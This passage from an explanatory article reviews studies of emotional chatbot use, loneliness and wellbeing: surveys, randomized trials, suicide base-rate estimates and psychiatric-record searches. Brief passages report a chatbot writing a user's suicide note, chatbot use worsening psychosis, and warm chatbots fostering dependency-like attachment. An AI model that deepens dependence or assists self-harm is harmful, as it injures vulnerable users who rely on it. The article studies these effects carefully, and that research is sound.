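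People look for comfort when they feel bad, so emotional users would be expected to be more distressed than other users even if chatbots had no effect. Researchers call it reverse causation when an outcome such as loneliness leads to the behaviour that seems to cause it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 AI users are severely distressed and that chatbots have no effect on anyone. Half of the distressed people use a chatbot for emotional support, as do 280 of the other 900. Severe distress would then affect 50 of the 330 emotional users (15 percent) but only 50 of the 670 others (7.5 percent), making it about twice as common among emotional users.

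Reverse causation could even hide a benefit. If the chatbot had relieved ten of the 50 distressed emotional users, 12 percent of emotional users would still be severely distressed, compared with 7.5 percent of other users. People who take antidepressants are more depressed on average than people who don't, but few people would conclude from this alone that the pills cause depression.

A third factor can produce the same pattern. Someone who loses a job, for example, may be unhappier and also have more time to talk to a chatbot. Researchers try to account for this by comparing people who are similar in other respects, but their results depend on which characteristics they choose. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Chatbot use did not directly predict loneliness,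 but neuroticism, social network size and problematic use of the chatbot all helped to explain it.

This seems to suggest that ordinary use isn't to blame for loneliness, but that conclusion is doubtful because the model controls for problematic, or compulsive, use. If heavy use sometimes becomes compulsive, and compulsive use makes people lonelier, controlling for compulsive use removes part of the effect of heavy use. But if researchers left it out, they might blame the chatbot for the loneliness of people who were already prone to compulsive habits. They can't determine from a single survey which model is right.

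Loneliness is also only one of the things a chatbot might change. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed data from 467 people who used AI socially, most of them with general-purpose chatbots. They sorted them into five groups, from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who felt intimately bonded with it. The sense of being cared for and connected rose steadily across these groups, but loneliness varied only weakly. People can feel that a chatbot cares about them and still wish they had more friends, so a survey about comfort may give much more hopeful results than one about loneliness.

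### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use

If researchers survey the same people repeatedly, they can check whether loneliness rises before or after chatbot use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) did this with more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that participants could answer four surveys over 12 months. Each time, they reported how often in the past four months they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as advice on life decisions, regular social conversation or companionship. Between 26 and 30 percent had done so in each period.

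Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt and with a broader measure of social connection.

| Measure of loneliness | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
|---|---|---|
| Single question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant association |

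The evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots is stronger than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because only the first result appeared with both measures. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests the results differ because social connection is a fairly stable part of how people see themselves, and she would not expect chatbots to change it within a few months.

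This is plausible, but the broader measure was sensitive to some changes. Participants who went through a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later. If social chatbot use affects connection over the same period, the effect is probably much smaller than that of a breakup.

Because Folk and Dunn studied increases in use and loneliness, their result is harder to explain by a lasting difference between shy and outgoing people. Something that changes over time could still be responsible. For example, slowly worsening depression might lead a man to start talking to a chatbot in March and to feel cut off from his friends by July. The researchers checked for major life events such as moving house, breakups and becoming a parent, but depression can develop gradually without any such event.

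Fewer than half of the participants, 979 of 2,149, completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. In exploratory work, researchers do not commit in advance to one test, so a positive result is more likely to be due to chance. Dunn thinks that chatbot companionship can "potentially exacerbate" loneliness, and that its effect on severely lonely people remains unknown.

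A smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), followed up on a five-week experiment from 2024. Some participants in that experiment had used a chatbot for emotional conversations for at least ten minutes a day, while others had carried on as usual, and neither group became measurably more dependent. A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered questions about problematic use, meaning use that they found hard to control and that interfered with their lives. Such use overlaps with emotional reliance.

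People with stronger motives for using AI in 2024 reported more problematic use in 2025. Among those whose motives were mainly practical, emotional use accounted for almost all of this link. Suh and colleagues conclude that a shift towards emotional use could be a warning sign, and that it matters more than how often someone uses AI.

Their evidence for that drift is limited because they measured problematic use only in 2025, so some people may already have had the problem when they described their motives. The two questionnaires also overlap. Emotional use included turning to AI to manage one's feelings, while the original scale for problematic use covered turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. Someone who uses a chatbot to calm down could score higher on both, even if the habit does them no harm.

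### A year with Character.AI users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* (2026), recruiting them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. An average of 12 months later, 439 of them completed a second survey. Both surveys included six questions about wellbeing, on topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and belonging. The researchers also measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them.

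After adjusting for wellbeing at the start, Zhang and colleagues found no significant direct association between any of these kinds of engagement and wellbeing a year later. For intensity of use, the direct estimate was −0.03 SD of wellbeing per SD of use (confidence interval −0.13 to +0.06). This range is consistent with a small harm, no effect or a slight benefit.

They did find significant indirect associations of −0.02 to −0.03, which ran through continued engagement. For companionship, the result was significant when they judged it from people's own descriptions of their relationships with chatbots, but not when they used the participants' ratings of their purposes. An indirect association is the product of two others. For intensity of use, the calculation was:

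indirect association = link from earlier use to later use × link from later use to later wellbeing = 0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

A difference of 0.03 SD is roughly 0.04 points on the study's seven-point wellbeing scale, far too little for one person to notice. The direct effect alone slightly understates any harm from early use, because it excludes effects that work through continued use. Adding the direct and indirect effects gives about −0.06 SD, which is still small.

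The larger difficulty is that the second link compares answers from the same questionnaire. People who were using Character.AI heavily at follow-up had somewhat lower wellbeing then than their earlier wellbeing would predict. Heavy use may have made them unhappier, but someone whose father died in the tenth month could have become unhappy first and then started using the chatbot every night. Multiplying this link by the first one, which mainly shows that heavy users tend to remain heavy users, doesn't establish whether the heavy use or the drop in wellbeing came first.

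Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing with a simulation. To approximate chatbot use in the months they had not observed, they replaced the follow-up measure of use with various mixtures of the baseline and follow-up measures. Use remained associated with lower wellbeing in every version, which is some reassurance. However, the association was stronger when the mixture contained more of the follow-up measure. We would expect this if people were turning to the chatbot when they were unhappy, but it would also fit a harm that fades quickly.

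The researchers' second explanation is displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot replaces time with people. Heavier users at follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about in-person time only in the second survey, so they couldn't check whether it had fallen since the first. The same pattern could appear without displacement if, for example, students whose friends had moved away saw fewer people, felt worse, and talked to a chatbot more.

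According to the abstract, lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the links between engagement and wellbeing, but the estimates suggest that it accounted for less than a third of the association for each of the three kinds of engagement. For intensity of use, the association through in-person time was −0.02, about a quarter of the total, and −0.06 remained after accounting for it. The remaining associations were no longer statistically significant, but that doesn't mean they had disappeared.

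Of the original sample, 743 people (63 percent) did not complete the second survey. Most had not refused; about 60 percent of the original participants were no longer active on the website Prolific, so the researchers could not contact them. People probably leave Prolific for many reasons unrelated to chatbots, so this is less alarming than if hundreds had dropped out because Character.AI had upset them.

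Still, the people who returned for the second survey were not typical of the original sample. They had been less happy and had used chatbots less at the start, and 52 percent of them were single, compared with 41 percent of the original sample. Their lower initial happiness explains at least part of the difference in mean life satisfaction, which was 4.99 among the 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 in the second. The published averages therefore overstate any decline.

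The main analysis avoids that mistake by comparing each person's later wellbeing score with their earlier one. It also adjusts statistically for how likely each person was to return. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can't remove bias from characteristics they did not observe. The study would overstate the chatbot's harm if heavy users whose lives had improved were especially likely to leave Prolific, and understate it if most of the heavy users who left had fallen into a crisis.

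Every participant had used Character.AI for more than a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year. Any harm or benefit from those early months would already be part of the starting wellbeing score that the study adjusts for, so the study can detect only later changes. It also had no group of people who had never used the app.

Zhang and colleagues infer that sustained use may lower wellbeing by replacing human contact, and they recommend chatbots that encourage people to spend time with each other. That advice is sensible and would probably do little harm even if the explanation were wrong. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that people who use Character.AI heavily tend to be slightly less happy than their earlier wellbeing would predict. The researchers suggest that future studies use three or more surveys, which could test whether heavier use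 comes before less time with friends, and whether lower wellbeing follows. Even then, an earlier event such as a divorce could have caused all three.

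## What randomized trials have found

In a randomized trial, events such as a divorce are about as likely in one group as in the other, so they distort the results much less than in a survey. But trials of chatbots also seem to contradict each other. A chatbot relieved loneliness in some trials, made no difference in others, and in one did less good than texting another student.

Most of this disagreement comes from what researchers compared the chatbot with. Suppose that over two weeks, loneliness falls by 1 point among students who get nothing, 3 points among those who keep a journal, 3 points among those who talk to a chatbot, and 5 points among those who text another student. The chatbot is then 2 points better than nothing, equal to journaling, and 2 points worse than texting another student, even though its users' loneliness falls by the same amount in each comparison.

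| Comparison group | Benefit of the chatbot in this example | What such a trial can show |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or a waiting list | 2 points | Whether a chatbot is better than getting nothing |
| Another activity | 0 points | Whether it is better than spending the time differently |
| Another person | −2 points | Whether it can match human company |
| Another chatbot | Unknown | Whether one design or topic is better than another |

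### Chatbots compared with nothing

People given therapy chatbots such as Therabot, which is designed to treat mental illness, have done better than people on a waiting list. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder product called Flourish, an app in which a chatbot named Sunnie offers support and suggests activities. In autumn 2024, the researchers divided 486 students at three American institutions, most of whom were not ill, into a group that received the app and a group that went on a waiting list.

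After six weeks, the students with the app reported 0.33 SD more positive emotion than those on the waiting list. At that difference, the average app user reported more positive emotion than about 63 percent of the waiting-list group. Both groups became less lonely during the term, the app group slightly faster. The app had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

Some of these benefits are uncertain. Six of about a dozen outcomes improved significantly more over time with the app, but only narrowly, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Testing many outcomes can produce some significant results by chance, and a standard correction for this would leave none of the six significant. All six results favoured the app, which is some evidence of a real effect, but they are not independent, because a student who feels happier will probably also report more belonging and less loneliness.

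Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, advises the company and owns shares in it. Colleagues without such ties led recruitment and data collection.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, 2026) found a larger effect from a single conversation in a study of 254 adults who had been through a breakup. One group only took a survey, while the other also talked to *overit*, a chatbot that helps people reinterpret what happened to them. A week later, distress had fallen 0.70 SD more in the chatbot group, and a smaller advantage seemed to last over the following month. The 0.70 estimate includes only people who completed the study, so it would be too high if those who found the conversation useless were more likely to drop out.

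Participants in trials like these know whether they have received the chatbot. Those who have may expect to feel better or want to please the researchers. Those on a waiting list may put off looking for other help. Cachia and colleagues accept that part of their result could come from these effects.

The results also transfer poorly to general-purpose chatbots. Sunnie directs students to short exercises, such as complimenting someone or going for a walk, and they used it for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week. ChatGPT has no programme of exercises unless the user asks for one, and a conversation can go on all night. Even if both run on the same language model, an app that gets a lonely student to talk to a classmate might make him less lonely, while a companion chatbot that keeps him up until 3 a.m. might make him lonelier.

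### Chatbots compared with other activities

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or, as a comparison, playing word games, which take up time and involve language but provide no company. Overall, Replika had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships.

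With about 90 people in each group, the confidence interval for a difference extends about 0.3 SD either way, or somewhat less if researchers adjust for starting scores. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect of three weeks with Replika, but it could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

Guingrich and Graziano also found that the Replika users who most wanted company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. The researchers think this may be cause for concern, but they didn't separate good effects from bad ones. Participants rated Replika's influence from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers counted only the distance from 4, so someone who found Replika very helpful would score the same as someone who found it very harmful. Participants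 also weren't randomly assigned to see the chatbot as more or less humanlike, so this result has the same weaknesses as a survey.

Experiments by De Freitas and three colleagues had more hopeful results. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a chatbot built for practical tasks. The main reason seemed to be that people felt heard.

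These findings are compatible with the Replika trial because the two teams measured different things. De Freitas and his colleagues measured momentary loneliness, while Guingrich and Graziano used a scale that includes statements such as "I am no longer close to anyone". A pleasant chat can change how lonely someone feels at that moment but is much less likely to change whether they are close to anyone.

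### Chatbots compared with another person

De Freitas's experiments also compared the chatbot with a person, and it relieved loneliness about as much as a conversation with a stranger did. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) found a different result in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. Of the 296 new university students in their experiment, only those who texted another student became less lonely. The researchers had based the chatbot's style of support on research about relationships, which gave it a good chance of success, but after two weeks the chatbot, called Sam, had done no better than a daily journal, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

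De Freitas raises two objections. The first is that the students who texted each other had already met briefly face to face. This makes it harder to tell whether the texting itself was responsible, but it also makes the comparison more realistic, because people mostly text people they have met. The second is that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations, which could matter a good deal because friends normally remember what they have talked about.

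A fellow student might also become a friend or introduce her partner to other people, an advantage that better messages from Sam could not remove. A single conversation with a stranger offers little chance of either, which may be why De Freitas and his colleagues found no such gap.

Another person is the right comparison only for some users, depending on what they would otherwise do. The students had someone to text because researchers found them a partner. For a widower awake at night with nobody to call, the realistic alternative is closer to a journal or nothing. The comparison is more relevant to a student who would otherwise have gone out with her flatmates, though texting an assigned partner probably understates what she gives up.

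### ChatGPT compared with itself

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which all 981 participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

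Neither the way of talking nor the topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Each topic had about 330 participants, so the confidence interval for a difference between two topics is about ±0.15 SD before adjusting for starting scores. Smaller differences could exist, but the trial found no evidence that a warm voice or a personal topic does the average adult much harm within a month.

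In the same trial, participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. This result is correlational, because the trial randomly assigned conversation topics but let participants choose how long to talk. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but a breakup during the month, for example, could still have increased both loneliness and use. To find out whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers would have to randomly assign the amount of use.

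Fang and colleagues also compared text with voice after adjusting for time spent, and text looked worse. This adjustment undoes some of the benefit of randomization because people spent more time with the voice versions. Half an hour a day might be ordinary for a voice user but unusual for someone who types, so comparing people with equal usage could mean comparing ordinary voice users with unusually keen, and perhaps unusually lonely, text users.

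On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the month than at the beginning. ChatGPT may have helped, but the cause could also be the season, or that people who start out very lonely tend to become somewhat less lonely anyway.

### A chatbot with five degrees of warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the effect of a chatbot's manner much more precisely. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. Relationship-seeking chatbots joke, express simulated emotions, claim to have had life experiences and show a personal interest in the user, while relationship-avoiding ones are cold and formal.

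Kirk and colleagues produced these differences with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a type of behaviour inside a language model. Written instructions would have been simpler, but a participant could undo their effect by asking the chatbot to talk like a close friend. The researchers trained a vector for relationship-seeking in Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, and added it to the model's internal activity during conversations. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five versions, from very cold to very warm. When they simulated users who asked for a different style, strongly steered versions barely changed, whereas models that relied on written instructions changed by about four points on a ten-point scale.

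The 3,534 participants belonged to two studies. The larger one began with 1,996 of the 2,028 British adults who had answered the survey about AI companionship. They talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were randomly assigned to a version of the chatbot, to conversations about either emotional topics or British politics, and to a chatbot that did or did not remember previous conversations. About 91 percent of those who began were still taking part at the end, and there was no sign that dropout rates differed between versions. In the other study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

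The table gives the randomized results of the four-week study. The first column of results shows Kirk and colleagues' comparison of the two warm versions with the two cold ones. Emotional health combines answers about wellbeing, depression and anxiety. The other outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm versus cold chatbot | Emotional versus political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) | −0.06 SD (−0.11 to −0.01) |
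| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points | +3.5 points |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 points | +8.6 points |
| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | +7.5 points |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points | +5.7 points |

The first row is strong evidence that warmth made almost no difference to the average participant's emotional health within a month. The effect on social health, which covers loneliness and social connection, was also close to zero, at 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). But these figures compare a warm chatbot with a cold one, so they don't measure any benefit or harm that the two versions had in common.

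People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 SD, which would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile, a change they would not notice. Politics is an odd comparison, because few people who want to talk about a bereavement would otherwise discuss politics with a chatbot. The result also doesn't show whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good.

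Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had only one session. The emotional group's emotional health was no different (0.01 SD, −0.04 to 0.07), while the political group's was better by 0.09 SD. The researchers suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time that people could have spent on something more beneficial. However, as they acknowledge, people were not randomly assigned to the studies, so the two sets of participants may have differed from the start in ways that adjusting for their earlier scores did not remove.

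The confidence interval for the political group also appears to contain a misprint. The paper gives an estimate of 0.09 and an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, but an interval from this kind of analysis should be centered on the estimate, and the midpoint of this one is about 0.17. The estimate is more likely to be right than the interval. In the randomized comparison, the political group was 0.06 SD above the emotional group, which was 0.01 SD above the single-session group. This suggests a gap of about 0.07 SD between the political and single-session groups, much closer to 0.09 than to 0.17. If 0.09 is correct, the p-value in the paper implies an interval no wider than roughly 0.04 to 0.14.

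### Attachment without better health

The warm chatbot had clearer effects on how people felt about it. It made people sadder when their conversations finished at the end of the week, by 6 points out of 100, and this sadness grew over the month. In the first session, people found a warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than a cold one, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points, because they had come to enjoy the warm versions slightly less and the cold ones more.

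Kirk and colleagues relate this to research on addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They classified participants by whether their enjoyment of the chatbot and their sadness at parting from it were rising or falling. In 23 percent of participants, enjoyment fell while sadness rose, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that using a warm chatbot instead of a cold one increased the share of people with this pattern from about 21 to 25 percent, or one additional person in every 23. When they compared people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot to those who discussed politics with a cold one, they estimated one additional person in every 11.

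The classification depends only on the direction of the two trends, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly would count. The result therefore does not mean one new addict for every 23 users. Sadness was measured with a single question, and it rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. About a fifth of the people with a cold chatbot also showed the pattern, and it is hard to believe that so many became dependent on it in a month. These problems affect both groups, so the randomized difference between them still suggests that warmth makes this mild form of attachment somewhat more common.

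At the end, participants could finish immediately or spend a little unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44 percent said goodbye. This measure is useful because it doesn't rely on people's reports of their feelings, but the warm and cold groups did not differ significantly. Some people are polite to machines, and a cold chatbot may leave them feeling that the conversation is unfinished.

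Engagement and attachment were highest with the moderately warm version, which had a multiplier of 0.5, and lower with the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models that companies had released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model corresponded to a multiplier of about 0.3, fairly close to the level at which people became most attached.

### Comfort that doesn't accumulate

Among the participants who discussed emotional topics, Kirk and colleagues asked about mood just before and after each conversation. Averaged over the month, warm versions improved mood by about 2.5 points more than cold ones, but the improvement from a warm chatbot shrank by 0.12 points per session, or more than 2 points over twenty sessions.

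Other teams have found similar gaps between immediate and lasting effects. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the experiment with new students, told 404 Media that people do feel better when asked right after talking to a chatbot. De Freitas reports that in his team's week-long experiment, each day's conversation brought some relief, but the relief did not accumulate across days. Chatbots may therefore comfort people in the moment, as some say in interviews, without changing their wellbeing after a month, as trials have found.

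Temporary relief from loneliness is still a benefit. If a chatbot conversation makes a lonely man feel better for an hour every evening, he has thirty better hours a month, even though the effect may barely show up in a questionnaire about his life in general. A good television programme might help him as much, and few people would call television worthless because it doesn't cure loneliness. The relief becomes a problem if it replaces something that would have helped for longer, such as calling his sister, or if he feels too comforted to look for company.

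### Assigned use and chosen use

In all the trials so far, researchers decided who would use which chatbot. Outside a trial, people choose for themselves, and this seems to affect how much they value the conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which participants thought of a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then assigned each person one of these partners at random. The results cover 944 people, who each texted their partner for five minutes.

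Among people who had wanted an AI, those who got one found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than those who got a human did. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got an AI were somewhat more satisfied but did not find the conversation significantly more empathetic or enjoyable. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI. The difference therefore seems to come more from how people received the replies than from what the replies contained.

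A trial that assigns everyone to a chatbot combines these two kinds of people, so it may understate the comfort that willing users get. It may also hide larger effects on their health. Suppose a warm chatbot improved emotional health by 0.5 SD among the 8 percent of Kirk and colleagues' participants who already sought company or support from AI every week, and did nothing for anyone else. The average effect would be 0.04 SD, which is within the trial's confidence interval. A harm of the same size to the same people would be as hard to detect.

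Assigned use also tends to be light. Participants in these trials mostly had to talk to a chatbot for five or ten minutes a day, whereas some of the people in the lawsuits talked for hours. If a chatbot does harm only when it replaces sleep or time with friends, trials of ten minutes a day will not detect that harm.

Trials are also harder to interpret because many people in the comparison groups use chatbots anyway. The students waiting for Flourish, for example, could presumably still open ChatGPT. If a third of a comparison group uses a chatbot as much as the treated group does, and with the same effect, the trial will measure only two thirds of the true effect. As chatbots become more common, it gets harder to find people for comparison groups who don't use them.

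People assigned to use a chatbot may eventually choose to use one. After the five-minute conversations, 70 percent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a person. Part of this gap may reflect disappointment with the human partners, who were other participants with no particular skill at comforting people. Participants who had wanted a human partner got less emotional support than they had expected.

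Shi and colleagues also analysed preferences among the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial, and found that a month of daily conversations shifted those preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations were personal. This analysis measured what people said they would do. Fang and colleagues found that conversation topic had no significant effect on how much time the same participants spent with other people.

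### Short trials, old models and healthy volunteers

The trials described here lasted between a few minutes and six weeks, and some possible effects, such as losing a friend through lack of contact, would usually take longer to appear. It is also unsafe to assume that the observed trends would continue. The gap in engagement between warm and cold chatbots shrank from 11 points to 4 over twenty sessions. At that rate it would have reached zero about two weeks later, but it could equally have levelled off at 3 points and stayed there for years.

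Companies also replace their models faster than researchers can run and publish a trial. The Llama model in Kirk and colleagues' trial was already much smaller than the leading models when they used it. Shi and colleagues partly addressed this by running one experiment with GPT-4o and repeating it with Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model from a different company. The main results were similar, so people's reactions to a short supportive conversation may not depend much on the model. There is less reason to expect this in conversations involving delusions or suicidal crises, where a single bad reply could matter and companies have deliberately changed how their chatbots respond.

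The people in most danger are the least likely to take part in trials. Researchers often exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic, for ethical reasons, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for a month of daily questionnaires. Those who do take part are safer than ordinary users because researchers monitor them. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers to any harm, and people pressed it only because of technical faults. This is reassuring about those participants, but a trial of this size would be too small to measure deaths even without any screening.

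## Estimating how often severe harm occurs

ChatGPT has so many users that some of them would die by suicide every week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. To estimate how many deaths it causes or prevents, researchers have to compare the actual number of suicides among users with the number expected if it had no effect.

### How many deaths to expect by coincidence

About 720,000 people a year die by suicide worldwide, according to the World Health Organization figure in Fortune (2025). That is roughly 9 in every 100,000 people. NPR uses a figure of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT. If they died at the world rate, the total would be:

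900 million × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year, or about 1,560 a week

Sam Altman arrived at nearly the same number in September 2025, when the commentator Tucker Carlson asked him what kept him awake at night. Altman reasoned that 15,000 people a week die by suicide and about 10 percent of the world talks to ChatGPT, so 1,500 people a week talk to it and still die by suicide (The Singju Post, 2025). "They probably talked about it," he added. "We probably didn't save their lives."

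Altman's estimate of 1,500 suicides a week among ChatGPT users comes from multiplying two population figures. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by a tenth, about 1,650 would die each week, and if it lowered the risk by a tenth, about 1,350 would. His calculation would give 1,500 in both cases, so it doesn't measure how many deaths ChatGPT caused or prevented. He was also guessing when he said these users probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide, since many may have used it only for other things, such as recipes. In the same interview, he said he hears "all day" about lives that ChatGPT saved, but he gave no count.

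The world rate is also a rough guide because ChatGPT's users don't represent the world's population. About a quarter of people are under 15, and very few suicides occur at that age, so the rate among everyone else is closer to 12 per 100,000. That would raise the expected number of suicides to about 2,080 a week, or 2,770 if ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users. The number also depends on where users live, since the rate is about 14 per 100,000 in the United States and less than half that in many other countries.

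A proper adjustment would multiply the number of users of each age and sex in each country by the matching suicide rate, but OpenAI does not appear to have published its user numbers in that detail. Average rates between 6 and 14 per 100,000 a year would give between 1,040 and 2,420 deaths a week among 900 million users. If chatbot use raised or lowered suicides by 10 percent, the difference would be only about 160 deaths a week, which is much smaller than that range. Subtracting the expected number from even an exact count of deaths therefore could not reveal the effect.

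Coincidence could also produce many disturbing chat logs. If one in ten of the 1,560 had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, more than 8,000 families a year could find such a conversation after a death. The San Francisco proceeding contains only 33 lawsuits, and not all of them concern deaths. The number of reported deaths is therefore not evidence either way about whether chatbots have raised the suicide rate. Even a 5 percent increase would mean about 4,000 extra deaths a year, and nobody could distinguish those from the rest. But while coincidence can explain why someone who died had been using ChatGPT, it can't explain why ChatGPT wrote Sophie Rottenberg's suicide note.

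The same reasoning applies to psychosis. Around 27 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year, so about 240,000 of 900 million users would develop one even if chatbots had no effect.

### Why trials cannot settle it

Suppose that researchers give a chatbot to 2,028 people for four weeks, roughly the size of the trial by Kirk and colleagues, and nobody dies. This seems reassuring, but zero deaths is compatible with quite a high death rate. If each person's risk is *p*, the chance that none of *n* people dies is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, so statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

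highest plausible rate after no events = 3 ÷ number of people = 3 ÷ 2,028 ≈ 1 in 676

If 1 in 676 users died within four weeks, the deaths among 900 million users would total about 1.3 million, more than all the suicides in the world in a year. We can rule out a rate that high from death statistics, but not from the trial alone.

Measuring a realistic effect takes far more people. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent rise in a suicide rate of 14 per 100,000, a trial would need about 3 million people in each group for a year. The expected totals would be 420 suicides in one group and 504 in the other. Chance typically makes totals of this size differ by about 30, so a difference of 84 would be unlikely to arise by chance. With 300,000 people per group, the expected totals would be 42 and about 50, and chance could easily produce or hide a difference of 8.

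A trial among people at high risk could be smaller. If 1 percent of them would otherwise die within a year, it would need about 43,000 people per group. That is still more than ten times the size of any trial described so far, and an ethics committee would probably not let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot that might make them worse.

OpenAI could easily assign 3 million users to each of two versions of ChatGPT, but it doesn't normally learn which of its users die. Health authorities know who died but not who used a chatbot. Much of the problem is linking these two kinds of information.

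### What searches of medical records have found

Unlike company logs, psychiatric records contain diagnoses, and they sometimes mention chatbots. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of such records by Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group in Denmark. The researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with one region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025, looking for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read each note independently and agreed that 38 patients had used chatbots in ways potentially harmful to their mental health. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, 6 with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and 5 with eating disorders.

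The search also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to understand their symptoms. News summaries tend to leave this out. This count doesn't show that benefits and harms are equally common, because nurses may be more likely to record one than the other.

The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of everyone in the records but 30 percent of those whose notes mention a chatbot. Neither figure measures the risk to a patient who uses a chatbot. The 0.07 percent is probably too low, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and a patient who never mentioned them would count as unharmed. The 30 percent is probably too high, because staff had more reason to mention a chatbot when it seemed to be part of the problem. The researchers warned against reading their results as a rate or as proof of causation. Østergaard nevertheless thinks the cases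 are "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in notes that mention chatbots to greater awareness among staff, so a further rise would not necessarily mean more harm.

A newer American study looked only at psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee from December 2022 to April 2026. Among 215,712 patients, they found 73 with a psychotic disorder and a relevant mention of AI. In 28 of these, or 0.013 percent of all patients, chatbot use appeared to have made the psychosis worse. Another 17 had used AI for something harmless, such as finding recipes. Delusions have long involved the technology of the day, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Counting them by mistake would have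 doubled the number of cases.

Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in the illness. That could be right, but doctors may also ask more about recent habits when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time. The chatbot appeared to set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only 3 of the 28 cases, and to amplify existing symptoms in 18.

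The Vanderbilt researchers say that their figure of 0.013 percent "converges" with OpenAI's estimates of possible psychosis or mania. The comparison is unconvincing because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and messages in a typical week.

### A survey of readers and surveys of clinicians

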